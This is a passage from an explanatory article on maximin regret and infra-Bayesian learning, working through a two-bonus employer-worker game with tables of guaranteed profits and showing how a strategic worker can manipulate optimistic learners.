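The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes have deviated far enough from the learner's expectations, which may take only a few rounds. When choosing an option, it also considers outcomes outside the region and penalises them according to how surprising they would be. This lowers regret to order √T. For a million rounds, the rate falls from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

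Small changes to the problem can make it intractable. If each outcome is a list of shares that add up to 1, instead of a point in a ball, even finding the best option for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve maximum cut, the famous hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

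When choosing the best option for a known hypothesis is hard, learning must be hard as well. Otherwise, someone who knew the hypothesis could run a fast learner in a simulation, always give it the worst outcome the hypothesis allowed, and pick one of its choices at random, which would probably be close to the best. Kosoy and Pathak also find a case in which choosing the best option for a known hypothesis is easy but learning which hypothesis is true is still hard.

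There is little experimental evidence so far. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) simulated a learner that is based on a related theory and also chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward. In an environment with unknown probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learners. This was a small test of the quality the learner was designed for, so it is weak evidence of how the learner would perform in realistic games.

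### The guarantee in the two-bonus example

None of these papers discusses the two-bonus example, but their definitions apply to it. The employer's guarantee depends on how the worker might behave.

| Hypothesis about the worker | Guaranteed profit at 0.3 | Guaranteed profit at 0.7 | Best guarantee over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes an effort | 0.7 | 0.3 | 700 |
| Always makes an effort for 0.7, but may do anything at 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 300 |
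| May do anything at either bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the middle hypothesis, the explore-then-commit employer did almost perfectly. It earned 299.4 from the lying worker, so its maximin regret was 0.6, compared with a strategic regret of 400.6. Under the last hypothesis, no algorithm can have positive regret, so even an employer who kept offering 0.3 to a worker who had stopped working would meet the standard.

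The guarantee is reliable because it holds against every response the hypothesis allows, regardless of the worker's reasons or patience. But it is weak here because the employer and the worker partly share interests. When the worker refuses a bonus of 0.3, the worker loses 0.1 and the employer loses 0.7. A worst-case analysis doesn't take the worker's loss into account, so it allows for a worker who refuses even with nothing to gain.

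To get a useful guarantee, the employer has to rule out some kinds of behaviour, often based on what the worker wants. For example, it can reasonably assume that the worker will accept 0.7 if no higher bonus is available and a refusal could only lower later offers. The choice of hypotheses can therefore reintroduce assumptions about motives. If the worker does something that every hypothesis rules out, the guarantee no longer applies.

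Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low maximin regret can do better than the worst case. When several hypotheses are true at once, the learner does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. If the worker always makes an effort, the first two hypotheses in the table are both true, so an employer with low regret under each must earn close to 0.7 per round.

This helps with an honest worker, but a strategic worker can choose which hypotheses are true. Suppose the employer considers only the first two and starts with the favourable one. It offers 0.3 until the worker refuses, then pays 0.7 for the rest of the game. A worker who refuses in the first round makes the favourable hypothesis false and earns 499.5 instead of 100. The employer earns 299.7, almost the best guarantee under the remaining hypothesis. In a long game, any worker with a discount factor above 0.2 profits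 from refusing in the first round, so the optimistic employer is easier to manipulate than the one that used explore-then-commit.

The employer can combine a worst-case guarantee with a deterrent. Switching to 0.7 only after 161 refusals in a row deters a self-interested worker with γ = 0.99, but a spiteful worker could refuse 160 times, work once and start again, leaving the employer with only 4.2 over 1,000 rounds. If the employer instead counts all refusals, consecutive or not, it earns at least 251.7 under the middle hypothesis, and the self-interested worker still has no reason to refuse. The employer would earn the full 700 from that worker, but only 251.7 from a fully patient one, who would refuse 161 times.
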